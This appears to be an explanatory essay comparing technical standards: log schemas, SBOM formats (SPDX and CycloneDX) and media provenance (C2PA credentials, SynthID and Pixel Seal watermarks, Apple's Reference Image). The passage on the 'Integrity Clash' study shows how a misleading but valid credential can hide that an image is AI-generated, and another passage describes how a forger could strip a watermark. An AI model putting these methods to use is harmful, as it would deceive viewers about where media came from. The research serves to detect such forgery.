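Suppose a company has 12 products that write logs and 3 tools that analyse them. If each uses its own field names, someone has to maintain 12 × 3 = 36 translations. With a shared schema, each product needs one translation into it and each tool needs one out of it, for a total of 15. If the makers of the products and tools adopt the schema, the company needs none. Vendors do some of this translation too. In *Common Event Expression*, a post on Splunk's site, Raffael Marty argued that they were spending their time interpreting other companies' logs instead of building better analysis.

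A vendor can still prefer its own schema. If a customer has written 200 alerts using one vendor's field names, it must rewrite and test them all to switch, so it will tolerate a somewhat higher price or a somewhat worse product. This lock-in is worth most to the vendor with the most customers, which fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility. A smaller vendor gains more from a shared schema because it makes it easier for customers to leave a larger competitor.

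Tracing vendors agreed to share instrumentation because it was expensive and earned them little. Each would otherwise have had to write and update recording code for every programming language and popular library. In *The Future of Tracing Is Open*, Datadog, a large monitoring vendor, announced that it would contribute its tracing libraries to OpenTelemetry. In the CNCF's graduation announcement, Michele Mancioppi of the vendor Dash0 said companies now compete on what they do with the data instead of on who collects the best data. Vendors have kept some influence over collection, though. In Elastic's survey, the share of users who got OpenTelemetry from a vendor rose from 44% to 60% in a year.

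Schemas for security analysis are closer to what vendors sell. A detection rule that looks for 50 failed logins followed by a success depends on field names, and a vendor may have written thousands of such rules. Elastic would have to rewrite its rules to abandon ECS.

Buyers could push vendors harder to support open standards. Cribl cites a survey in which 77% of security professionals wanted vendors to support them, and in a Grafana Labs survey the same percentage said open source and open standards were at least somewhat important to their monitoring strategy. But when Grafana Labs asked its respondents to pick up to three main criteria for choosing a new tool, only 12% picked the ease of switching to another tool later. A vendor that keeps its own schema loses few sales among customers who rank cost and ease of use first.

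## Software bills of materials: SPDX and CycloneDX

A software bill of materials (SBOM) records what a program contains, whereas logs record what it does while it runs. An SBOM lists the program's components with their versions and suppliers, and shows which component depends on which. One product can have hundreds or thousands of components, because programmers build on packages that other people publish, and those packages use further packages.

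The list is most useful when a component turns out to have a flaw. In December 2021 the public learned of one in Log4j, a free package that many Java programs use to write their logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log specially written text, for example by typing it into a search box. Suppose the bakery's online shop includes another company's search program, which contains Log4j 2.14.1, one of the affected versions. The bakery never installed Log4j and may not have heard of it. If it has complete SBOMs, it can search them for "log4j-core" and find the affected programs in minutes, instead of asking each supplier or examining every program itself.

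People who use a software bill of materials (SBOM) need to trust that it leaves nothing out. Under *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, someone whose SBOM does not list a flawed component should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. A single missing package can make that conclusion wrong.

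### The same component in two formats

Two formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs), SPDX and CycloneDX, are in wide use. *Survey of Existing SBOM Formats and Standards* (2021), by a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), traces SPDX to 2010, when software teams were repeating each other's analyses of the same open-source packages because they had no common way to share the results. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, has its roots in licence compliance, or checking that a company's use of each package is allowed. OWASP, a software security non-profit, started CycloneDX in 2017 as a security format that programs could produce and read.

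Here is a shortened entry for the bakery's Log4j package in SPDX 2.3:

```
{ "SPDXID": "SPDXRef-log4j-core",
  "name": "log4j-core",
  "versionInfo": "2.14.1",
  "supplier": "Organization: Apache Software Foundation",
  "licenseDeclared": "Apache-2.0",
  "licenseConcluded": "NOASSERTION",
  "externalRefs": [{
    "referenceType": "purl",
    "referenceLocator":
      "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1" }] }
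```

And here it is in CycloneDX 1.5:

```
{ "type": "library",
  "bom-ref": "log4j-core",
  "name": "log4j-core",
  "version": "2.14.1",
  "supplier": { "name": "Apache Software Foundation" },
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1" }
```

The string beginning `pkg:` is a package URL, an identifier that scanning programs look up in databases of known flaws. SPDX has separate fields for the licence the package's authors declare and the one the person preparing the SBOM concludes is correct. `NOASSERTION` means the preparer takes no position.

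The formats differ more outside these core fields. SPDX can record the licence of a single file, or of a few lines copied from another project. CycloneDX can list the online services a program calls, and a supplier can use it to state that a known flaw is not exploitable in a particular product.

SPDX became the international standard ISO/IEC 5962 in August 2021. Ecma International, an industry standards body, published CycloneDX as ECMA-424 in 2024 and issued a new edition in December 2025. The formal texts can lag behind the projects' own releases. SPDX has reached version 3.0.1, but CISA's 2026 guidance still cites the 2021 ISO/IEC text.

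A third format, the software identification (SWID) tag, had an ISO standard by 2012. Installing a program adds its tag to the computer and uninstalling it removes the tag, which suits a company that wants to count its installed software. The NTIA group treated SWID as an equal of the other two in 2021. CISA dropped it from the list in July 2026 because few tools supported it and it was not widely used as an SBOM.

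### Laws that left the format open

The NTIA group, which started work in 2018, decided early not to "proclaim a winner" because it judged that the formats served different users and that translating between them was feasible. In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity called for a definition of an SBOM's minimum contents. NTIA published one on 12 July 2021 and accepted SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags.

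CISA published a draft revision in August 2025 and the final version, with 17 partner agencies from around the world, on 29 July 2026. The final version names SPDX and CycloneDX as the formats in wide use and advises organisations to accept any format that is widely used, interoperable and machine-processable, but it creates no new requirements. In the United States, pressure on suppliers comes mostly from individual buyers. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) warns firms interested in the Golden Dome missile-defence programme that they will need to document their components throughout the supply chain. According to TechTarget, Lockheed Martin requires SBOMs from its critical software suppliers.

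The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 has a stricter SBOM requirement but leaves the format just as open. Manufacturers must include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation, in a "commonly used and machine-readable format". The European Commission can specify the format later. The Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaking its essential requirements.

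The Act requires an SBOM to cover at least a product's top-level dependencies. For the bakery's shop, a list that stopped there would include the search program but not the Log4j package inside it, so the bakery would also need the search program's own SBOM. CISA's new version calls for every component at every level, while the 2021 version called for only the top level.

### What conversion loses

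Tools can translate between SPDX and CycloneDX only in part, according to Alrich (2022), who writes about SBOMs. The minimum fields translate, but each format has 50 to 100 fields, and many have no counterpart in the other. Many people in the industry nevertheless thought the choice of format hardly mattered. Alrich described a panel at which another speaker said that tools could always translate one format into the other, and he called this the consensus view.

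Georgiadou, Gavrila and colleagues (2025), in *SBOM Landscape Analysis*, a draft guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, put figures on the loss:

| Information | Preserved from SPDX to CycloneDX | Preserved from CycloneDX to SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Core metadata | 95% | 95% |
| Dependencies | 90% | 90% |
| Licences | 75% | 85% |
| How the program was built | 70% | 85% |

The guide does not explain how these percentages were calculated, so they are best read as expert estimates. Its field-by-field comparison is more concrete. SPDX can distinguish components that a program links to while running from those built into it, but CycloneDX has no native equivalent. Converting to CycloneDX requires simplifying complex licence terms, which creates a legal risk, and the guide recommends keeping the original SPDX file. An inventory converted from CycloneDX to SPDX may lack the online services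 listed in the original.

Anchore's *Format Conversion*, the manual for the converter in the popular SBOM generator Syft, likewise recommends keeping a master copy in Syft's own format and producing SPDX and CycloneDX files from that, instead of converting one into the other. Names, versions, licences and relationships between packages survive conversion reliably, but file locations and details of how Syft found each package may not. Other toolmakers also use their own intermediate formats. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) found 15 tools, 18% of those it examined, that convert, merge or compare formats, and warned that different intermediate formats may match fields differently and so produce inconsistent results.

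### Different tools, different ingredients

Disagreement between SBOM generators is a much larger problem than conversion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 popular C/C++, Java and Python projects in October 2024. They repeated the test with newer versions a year later, and the two rounds produced 55,444 files. They measured the agreement between two lists for a project by dividing the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists 10 packages, another lists 40 and 8 match, the agreement is 20%.

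| Average agreement on packages | C/C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different tools, 2024 | 7.8% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Between different tools, 2025 | 6.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Between a tool's 2024 and 2025 versions | 51.6% | 52.6% | 47.0% |

Leaving out ScanCode raises the 2024 averages only to about 10%, 16% and 13%, even though it found none of the dependencies in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. The sample contained 660 packages from 100 Python projects. GitHub's tool worked on only 36 of the projects, where it found 58.5% of the packages, and no other tool found more than 43%. These results were low partly because the projects gave no explicit version for about three-quarters of the packages. Tools might agree more on finished products than on the source code that Wang and colleagues tested.

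The formats do little to prevent such errors. Every tool filled in all the mandatory fields, but CycloneDX requires only two, the name and version of the format. GitHub's tool never listed a package's supplier, although the US minimum elements required it.

Neither standard settles which packages belong on the list. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) gives the example of packages used only during development, which early versions of the generator Trivy left out and Syft included. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compared Syft, Trivy and a third tool on JavaScript and Rust projects, also traces differences in their output to gaps in the standards. It warns that manufacturers could violate the Cyber Resilience Act because of their tools and have no way to notice.

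In *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection* (2024), O'Donoghue, Boles and colleagues measured how the choice of SBOM tool and format affects the vulnerabilities a security team finds. They used both Syft and Trivy to generate SPDX and CycloneDX files for 2,313 Docker images (packaged programs). They then ran the files through three scanners, which report known flaws in the listed components, and analysed the 1,303 images that all three could process.

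| Scanner | Same number of flaws from Syft's and Trivy's files, CycloneDX | Same number, SPDX | Generator whose files yielded more flaws on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy's own scanner | 12% | 7% | Trivy, by about 300 to 400 |
| Grype, from Syft's maker | 2% | 2% | Syft, by about 440 to 470 |
| CVE-bin-tool, from Intel | 52% | 34% | Syft, by about 6 to 17 |

The Trivy and Grype scanners both reported more flaws when the SBOM came from a generator made by the same company as the scanner. More reports are not necessarily more accurate, but the pattern suggests that SBOMs work best with tools from the company that made their generator, despite the shared format. The format also had some effect, as Trivy's scanner found no flaws in most of the SPDX files that Syft generated. O'Donoghue and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the choice of generator matters more than the choice of format.

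CISA removed an older provision about tolerating mistakes from its 2026 guidance, saying that data quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate SBOMs. However, Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement between 2024 and 2025.

### Whether anyone reads the files

Organisations seem to be much further along in producing SBOMs than in using the ones they receive. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) summarises a 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, in which 76% were working on SBOMs but respondents were unsure what value the files had for customers. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) reports from interviews that using SBOMs received from suppliers was "not yet happening". Some of the firms may have seen producing SBOMs as a formality that nobody strictly enforced. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*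 (2026) similarly suggests, based on conversations at industry meetings, that customers do not know what to do with the files.

This evidence consists of interviews, impressions and one survey that is now four years old. CISA refers to a growing number of organisations that use SBOMs but gives no count. Developers have their own reason to keep SBOMs, which help them track flaws in their products. The Cyber Resilience Act gives them another reason. FreeBSD, a free operating system project, says its SBOM work in 2026 has focused more on the Act. The Act may do less for customers, because manufacturers do not have to publish their SBOMs.

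### Why both formats survive

The converter formula from the first section offers one explanation. The core fields translate well, so a firm using either format loses little by staying with it. In practice, producers may not need to convert at all, because three of the six generators that Wang and colleagues tested write both formats, which lets a producer supply whichever one a customer wants. As with a good converter, choosing one format does not cut a firm off from users of the other. The measurements also suggest that merging the formats would bring little benefit, since most of the disagreement between tools would remain.

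SPDX and CycloneDX arose as separate formats because they served different purposes, but that difference is shrinking. SPDX 3.0 expanded its security features, and CycloneDX is adding detailed records of commercial licences. The communities around them still differ. *The State of the SBOM Tool Ecosystems* counted 470 tools for SPDX and 171 for CycloneDX. This lead would probably have drawn users towards SPDX if choosing CycloneDX had meant giving up SPDX's tools, although the number of tools is only a rough guide to the number of users.

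SPDX and CycloneDX have both lasted, and the best explanation is that toolmakers can support both with little effort. Governments' neutrality also helped, because a law that named one format could have outweighed every other factor. But neutrality does not explain why these two survived. SWID had the same official approval in 2021 and an older ISO standard, yet it fell out of use because few toolmakers supported it.

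### Harmonisation instead of merger

Efforts to bring the formats together have focused on translating between them and making tools agree. The Linux Foundation's *CISA, DHS S&T and OpenSSF Announce Global Launch* (2024) reported the April 2024 release of Protobom, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that reads and writes both formats. Seven companies had built it with money from the Department of Homeland Security. One of them, Chainguard, promoted it in a post titled *Can Protobom end the SBOM format wars?* Protobom aims to read either format without loss and to document whatever it cannot preserve when writing. It leaves out information about flaws and how programs were built. Two years after its release, CISA's guidance still named two formats.

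*CISA, Carnegie Mellon launch SBOM harmonization project comparing transparency processes* (Livesay, 2024) reported in November 2024 on a study of why tools produce different SBOMs. Anchore's *Going All In* describes how participants produced SBOMs for the same eight software projects. Later rounds of measurement in 2025 and 2026 still found wide disagreement. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, wrote in a post quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US and 14 Allies Release Joint Guidance on Software Bill of Materials* that divergent implementations could hold back adoption. OpenSSF has called fragmentation across formats, standards and compliance rules the main obstacle to wider use.

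The formats are gaining features that may be hard to translate from one to the other. CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. The new version adds threat models, the origins of raw materials in hardware, and records of what an AI agent may do and what it has done.

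## Content credentials and watermarks

Unlike the communities behind SPDX and CycloneDX, the two groups that wanted to record where photographs, videos and sound recordings come from began working together before either had many users. For five years, their format for signed metadata, the content credential, had no serious rival. Use of the format has grown much more slowly than agreement on it. Meanwhile, invisible watermarks have spread among the companies whose AI models generate media.

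### Two projects, one specification

Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 with the New York Times and Twitter, partly so that photographers and artists could attach a record of authorship and editing to their work. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the New York Times and Microsoft started Project Origin so that viewers could tell whether a clip with a broadcaster's logo really came from that broadcaster. In February 2021 Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, Arm, Intel and Truepic, which makes software for verified photographs, founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write one specification for both purposes. They published the first full version in January 2022.

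The two projects that merged to form C2PA shared The New York Times as a member, had no installed base to protect, and both needed a signed statement that travels with a file. They therefore had less to overcome than OpenTracing and OpenCensus did when they merged. Google joined C2PA's steering committee in February 2024, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon followed later that year.

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) still exists as a wider community that promotes the format and publishes free software for it. The CAI's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members, but membership is a weak measure of use because a member may never sign a file.

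### What a credential contains

Suppose the bakery's owner photographs a wedding cake with a camera that supports C2PA, crops the picture on a computer and sends it to a customer.

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as "created" and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the image data and stores it as another assertion, which ties the credential to the file.
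3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with its private key. The result is a manifest, the technical name for a content credential, and the camera stores it in the image file.
4. A timestamp service signs the date. Without a timestamp the credential becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires, but a camera that was offline can get one later.
5. The editing program checks the camera's credential, records the result and writes a new manifest. This lists the original photograph as an "ingredient", reports the crop and includes a fresh hash and signature.
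6. The customer's viewing program recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificate authority behind the signer on C2PA's trust list.

The customer should then see who signed the picture and what they reported doing to it. The specification defines 20 standard kinds of assertion but requires only two, the list of actions and the hash. Developers have since proposed similar manifests for the actions of AI agents.

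In a reply to its critics, C2PA (2025) stresses that a credential does not show whether the signer's statements are true. A DKIM signature has the same limit. If the bakery photographs a rival's cake and claims to have baked it, the credential will still be valid.

The trust list works much like the lists of certificate authorities that browsers keep. C2PA added an official list to its specification in January 2024 and now manages it through a conformance programme. The maker of a camera, generator or viewer signs a legal agreement, supplies evidence that its product follows the specification and meets security requirements, and then appears on a public list. The certificate for a signing product also records the product's security level, so a checker can tell a well-protected camera from a less secure app.

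A credential is easy to lose. Its hash usually covers the exact data in the file, so saving a photograph at lower quality breaks the match even if nobody can see a difference. A screenshot creates a new file with no credential.

### A mark in the pixels

A watermark puts the signal into the image itself. In a common design, engineers train two neural networks together. One changes the pixels slightly to hide a message, and the other learns to recover it from compressed or cropped copies. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides its mark in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of sound recordings.

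Watermark detection is a statistical test. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal, a watermark published by Meta that hides a 256-bit message. In an unmarked image, about 128 bits match by chance. They counted a watermark as present if at least 192 bits matched. If the bits matched independently, like coin tosses, an unmarked image would reach that threshold less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

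Real detectors make mistakes. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites a test that DeepMind's own researchers ran on SynthID-O, a version for partner companies. Under the worst distortions they tried, SynthID-O found 99.72% of watermarked images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next-best method found 83.37%.

Even a 0.1% false-positive rate can matter when marked images are rare. Suppose a moderator checks a million images, of which 1,000 have the mark. The detector finds 997 of them and wrongly flags 999 unmarked images, so about half its alarms are false. If half the images had the mark, only about one alarm in a thousand would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more marked images.

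Anyone can check a content credential with the signer's public key. A watermark detector is harder to share, because a forger with unlimited access could alter an image slightly, test it and repeat until the mark disappeared. A forger who learned how the mark works might also add it to a genuine photograph to make it seem fake. Owners therefore tend to keep the detector on their own servers and answer queries, which lets them decide who may ask, how often and about whose images.

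### From the camera to the viewer

Credentials help the public only if every step between the camera and the viewer preserves them. By late 2026, the early steps had much better support than the later ones.

| Step | Who supports credentials | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo from its camera app; Leica, Nikon and Sony offer signing on some models | Apple, which uses its own system |
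| AI generators | OpenAI has signed images since 2024 | Many smaller generators |
| Editing tools | Adobe Photoshop, Google Photos | Programs that drop or ignore credentials |
| Platforms | TikTok reads them | Platforms that remove them on upload |
| Viewers | The Content Credentials Verify website, OpenAI's checker for its own files | Automatic display wherever people see pictures |

Lynch and Hanna (2025), of Google, announced the Pixel feature, which put signing into an ordinary phone. AI image generators lag further behind, and Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit by Rijsbosch and others in which only 38% of them had adequate watermarking. None of these figures gives the share of online pictures with a valid credential, which would be the best single measure of use.

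A viewer sees a credential only if every step succeeds, so the success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all photographs get a credential, 80% of those keep it through editing, 30% of those keep it on a platform, and 20% of viewers use a program that displays it. The share of views with a visible credential is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%. Giving every photograph a credential would raise this to 4.8%, while getting platforms to preserve 90% of credentials instead of 30% would raise it to 7.2%.

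Tests suggest that platforms were the weakest step. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a content credential to eight social platforms. None kept the credential for viewers to inspect, and only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial, in a note inside the description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 test posts of AI-generated material. Both tests are now a year old, but in May 2026 OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* still listed uploads and downloads among the ways credentials get lost.

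Platforms started removing metadata for reasons unrelated to C2PA. Smaller files load faster, and a photograph's metadata can reveal where someone lives. An older version of C2PA's guidance for developers acknowledged that stripping metadata was common practice and that the groups behind the JPEG and MPEG formats encouraged it. It cited the New York Times, a founder of the CAI, as an example of a publisher that stripped metadata.

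A missing credential is therefore as hard to interpret as Bob's unsigned email, and no gatekeeper refuses images that lack credentials. The software engineer Sean Goedecke expects adoption across all images to take many years, and warns that C2PA will attract attention as "safety theater" long before it becomes useful.

### Why OpenAI adopted Google's watermark

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that its generated images would carry SynthID watermarks as well as credentials. It had also become a conforming C2PA generator. The company argued that the two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses, since a credential can give a detailed history and a watermark can survive a screenshot. It extended SynthID to audio in July.

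Content credentials and watermarks are a clear case of layering. C2PA's specification allows a watermark to act as a "soft binding", a link that lets a viewer find a stored copy of a credential that someone has removed from the file. This works only if someone keeps the copy and the viewer can read the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to craft an image that matches somebody else's soft binding.

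Watermarks compete with each other. SynthID and Pixel Seal both mark AI-generated images, but a detector for one cannot read the other. If five companies each used their own watermark, a newsroom would need five detectors to check one picture. Converting one watermark to another is also harder than converting between SBOM formats, because the converter would need one company's secret detector and another's secret marking method.

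Google has reduced this problem by persuading other companies to use SynthID. In October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that anyone could use the SynthID detector, which only selected testers had been able to try since 2025. It recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple would follow soon. Users of the detector must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

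Rijo reports that the portal's terms ban automated bulk checking and that users face daily limits. A negative result is weak evidence, because the file may come from a company outside the group or the mark may have degraded. The portal carries a warning that it is not a general AI detector. Google said in May that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and that people had used the verification feature in its Gemini app 50 million times. At most about one in 2,000 marked files had therefore been checked with that feature.

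OpenAI accepted a rival's closed technology, whereas mail developers strongly resisted Microsoft's patented header check. One likely reason is that OpenAI can add SynthID to its own servers without asking millions of users to install anything. Another is that it kept C2PA, so it does not depend on Google alone. OpenAI also runs its own checker, which offers developers automated access but recognises only files from OpenAI's tools. Google's portal combines several companies' marks, but developers cannot use it at scale.

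### Apple's separate system for photographs

Apple adopted Google's SynthID watermark for AI images but rejected C2PA's approach to proving that a photograph is real. When it launched the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced an optional camera mode called Reference Image and promised to support SynthID. Chawake (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* that Apple would add the watermark to images from its Image Playground app and to some photos edited with AI. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) noted in November that the iPhone had no built-in way to read the watermark.

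A paper by its security engineers, Apple (2026), gives two reasons for avoiding the C2PA approach. Existing systems sign the picture after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the phone could substitute another image first. They can also tie a photographer in danger to a device or a name. Apple's alternative works as follows:

1. The user switches to Reference mode, and the camera sensor restarts in a state where its software cannot alter pixels.
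2. The sensor signs the raw data. The phone adds a signed timestamp that it obtained earlier, on average within the last 15 minutes, and requests another after the photograph, so the time of capture must lie between them.
3. If the user chooses, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check it, turn it into a viewable picture and sign the result.
4. Anyone who receives both versions can compare this reference picture with the edited photograph.

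Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, called the feature the most reliable capture method yet. Gregory worked on C2PA's analysis of possible harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He praised the feature's privacy because every reference picture has the same Apple signature. If photographs from one sensor begin to look physically implausible, Apple can revoke them all without exposing the photographer.

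Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) were less convinced, noting that a sensor will sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake. Apple runs a private AI check for fraud, but Gregory could not tell from Apple's paper whether the check looks for photographs of screens. The developers also pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

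| | Content credential | SynthID | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Who signed the file and what they reported doing | That AI from a participating company made or changed the file | What one iPhone sensor captured |
| Survives a screenshot | No | Usually | No |
| Who can check it | Anyone with compatible software | People whom the detector's owner admits | Users of Apple's Photos app and apps that add support |
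| Who decides which makers take part | C2PA | Google | Apple |

Apple's Reference Image and SynthID complement each other, since one identifies real photographs and the other AI-generated images. Reference Image and C2PA overlap at capture, so a newsroom that receives pictures from both Sony cameras and iPhones may have to check two kinds of signature. C2PA also covers later edits, whereas Reference Image reveals them only by comparison with the original. Reference Image is limited to the main camera of two expensive phones. At launch it was unavailable in China because of regulatory requirements, and users in the European Union could view reference images but not capture them.

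### A valid credential on an AI-generated image

Layered records help only if someone compares them. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated what they call the "Integrity Clash", in which a file's credential and watermark contradict each other even though each passes its own check.

They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image model, and added Pixel Seal watermarks. They then signed the same images with two different credentials. The honest one contained an entry like this:

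```
{ "action": "c2pa.created",
  "digitalSourceType": ".../trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
  "softwareAgent": "ImageModel/1.0" }
```

The misleading one replaced it with an entry like this:

```
{ "action": "c2pa.edited",
  "softwareAgent": "PhotoTool/2.0" }
```

The second entry omits the field that would identify the image as AI-generated. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the specification permitted this omission. They describe the credential as asserting human authorship, but strictly it records only an edit in a photo program, leaving the viewer to assume that a person made the picture.

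| Version of the 500 images | Watermark bits recovered, on average | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.2%, as expected from guessing | None |
| Watermarked | 99.9% | None |
| Watermarked, honest credential | 99.9% | Valid, discloses AI |
| Watermarked, misleading credential | 99.9% | Valid, reports only an edit |

The researchers uploaded one of the images to the Content Credentials Verify website. With the honest credential, the site labelled the image as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it presented the image as a human-edited picture and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the signer, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

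That warning matters because a forger would need a trusted certificate to avoid it. The paper suggests that a forger could get a trusted signature by using a conforming editor such as Photoshop, but it does not test this. An editor that finds an honest credential in the original file should list it as an ingredient, so the forger would first have to remove that credential, which a screenshot would do.

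The researchers propose reading both the credential and the watermark and flagging any disagreement. They compressed, cropped and simulated screenshots of the images before adding the misleading credential, and no image lost more than a tenth of its watermark bits. The combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly. The perfect score is partly due to the laboratory setting, in which the researchers controlled both the signing and the detector and used an unusually durable watermark. If a weaker watermark had failed, the combined check would have detected only the misleading credential.

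Nemecek and colleagues call the gap organisational because the check itself is simple. This is true for Pixel Seal, whose detector they could run themselves. But a platform that wanted to check every upload for SynthID would need Google's permission, because the public portal bans automated checks. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that editing programs look for watermarks before signing, which would require each program to have access to every major detector.

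### What the laws require

Few people refuse media that lack a provenance record, so the main penalty for leaving one out is legal. Three major sets of rules now cover AI-generated media.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. The article applies from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give companies until 2 December to mark the output of generators already on the market. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for both signed metadata and an imperceptible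 watermark, on the grounds that no single technique was enough.

The Act has already changed what companies do. On 5 October OpenAI said it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply. Copying text strips its metadata, so a text watermark instead slightly shifts the model's choice of words in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Simons reports that Anthropic also introduced text watermarks for its Claude models.

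California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to embed the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier in images, video and audio. Providers must also offer a free detection tool, but it only has to detect their own output, so the law does not push companies towards a shared detector. A later amendment extends the law to platforms and camera makers, and forbids large platforms from knowingly removing certain provenance data.

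China's rules require both visible and hidden labels. Services that distribute content must check for the hidden labels and tell users when material is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, requires a metadata field called `AIGC` with entries for the label, the producer and an identification number.

| Rules | Main dates | Do they name a format? |
|---|---|---|
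| EU, Article 50 | August 2026; December 2026 for existing generators | No |
| California | August 2026 for generators; January 2027 for large platforms; January 2028 for new cameras | No, but platforms must read data that follows a widely adopted specification from a standards body |
| China | September 2025 | Yes, its own metadata field |

California's wording favours C2PA in practice, because C2PA is the best-known open specification and SynthID is one company's technology. From 2027 the platform rule will also apply to the step where credentials most often disappeared in the tests. China's standard creates a separate format for its market, although a file could contain both an `AIGC` field and a C2PA credential. The `AIGC` field does not require a signature, so it is easier to add and to forge.

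### Privacy and trusted status

Provenance records can expose the people they are supposed to help. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined how organisations could connect C2PA credentials to commercial and government identity systems. Some supporters want creators' names attached to their work at all times, but many creators don't want to be identified. Someone who films police violence, for example, may be at risk if the video identifies them.

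Defenders reply that C2PA does not require a person's name and that its specification allows redaction, but leaving out the name may not be enough to protect a signer's privacy. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that the organisation that issued a signing certificate, and the people who check the signatures, may still be able to trace the signer. It gives the examples of a whistleblower who signs recordings with an employer's credential and wants to hide from that employer, and an anonymous artist who wants people to recognise a series of works as the same person's. They need different protections, since the artist wants the signatures to be linkable and the whistleblower does not.

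Some of the risk depends on how companies issue certificates. Lynch and Hanna write that Google designed the Pixel system so that nobody can link photographs to one another or to the person who took them. This partly answers Apple's complaint by showing that a C2PA camera does not have to expose its owner. Google's design does not protect users of other C2PA products whose makers reuse a certificate.

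The other dispute is over who gets trusted status. Independent developers can produce a technically valid credential with a certificate they made themselves, as Nemecek and colleagues did, but viewers will see a warning. C2PA argues that its programme is open to any company that meets published requirements, and that a certificate issued without such checks would be weak evidence of who is behind it. It created its own trust list because certificates for websites and PDF files serve a different purpose.

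Those requirements can still favour large firms. Lynch and Hanna reported in September 2025 that a mobile app could reach C2PA's highest available security level only on Android. An iPhone camera app therefore could not match Google's rating, however carefully its developer wrote it. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, helped build independent camera apps for human-rights work long before the big companies took an interest, and such apps depend on the phone maker for access to secure hardware.

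A credential system can also trust a device that it shouldn't. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras could sign an image it had not captured. Supporters can cite the revocation as evidence that the system can recover, while Apple can cite the flaw as a reason to sign data at the sensor. Apple's design removes some of the software that could fail, but Apple alone decides which cameras qualify, and the public must rely on it to find and correct its own mistakes.

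## Labour, forestry and company-reporting standards

Disputes over who sets the rules and who checks them have also divided industries outside computing. Since the 1990s, campaign groups and companies have written rival standards for how clothing factories treat their workers and how timber firms manage forests. Typically, an auditor visits the factory or forest, and outsiders learn the result from a certificate, label or report. Researchers have compared these standards more thoroughly than those for email or computer logs.

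### Four industries and eight explanations

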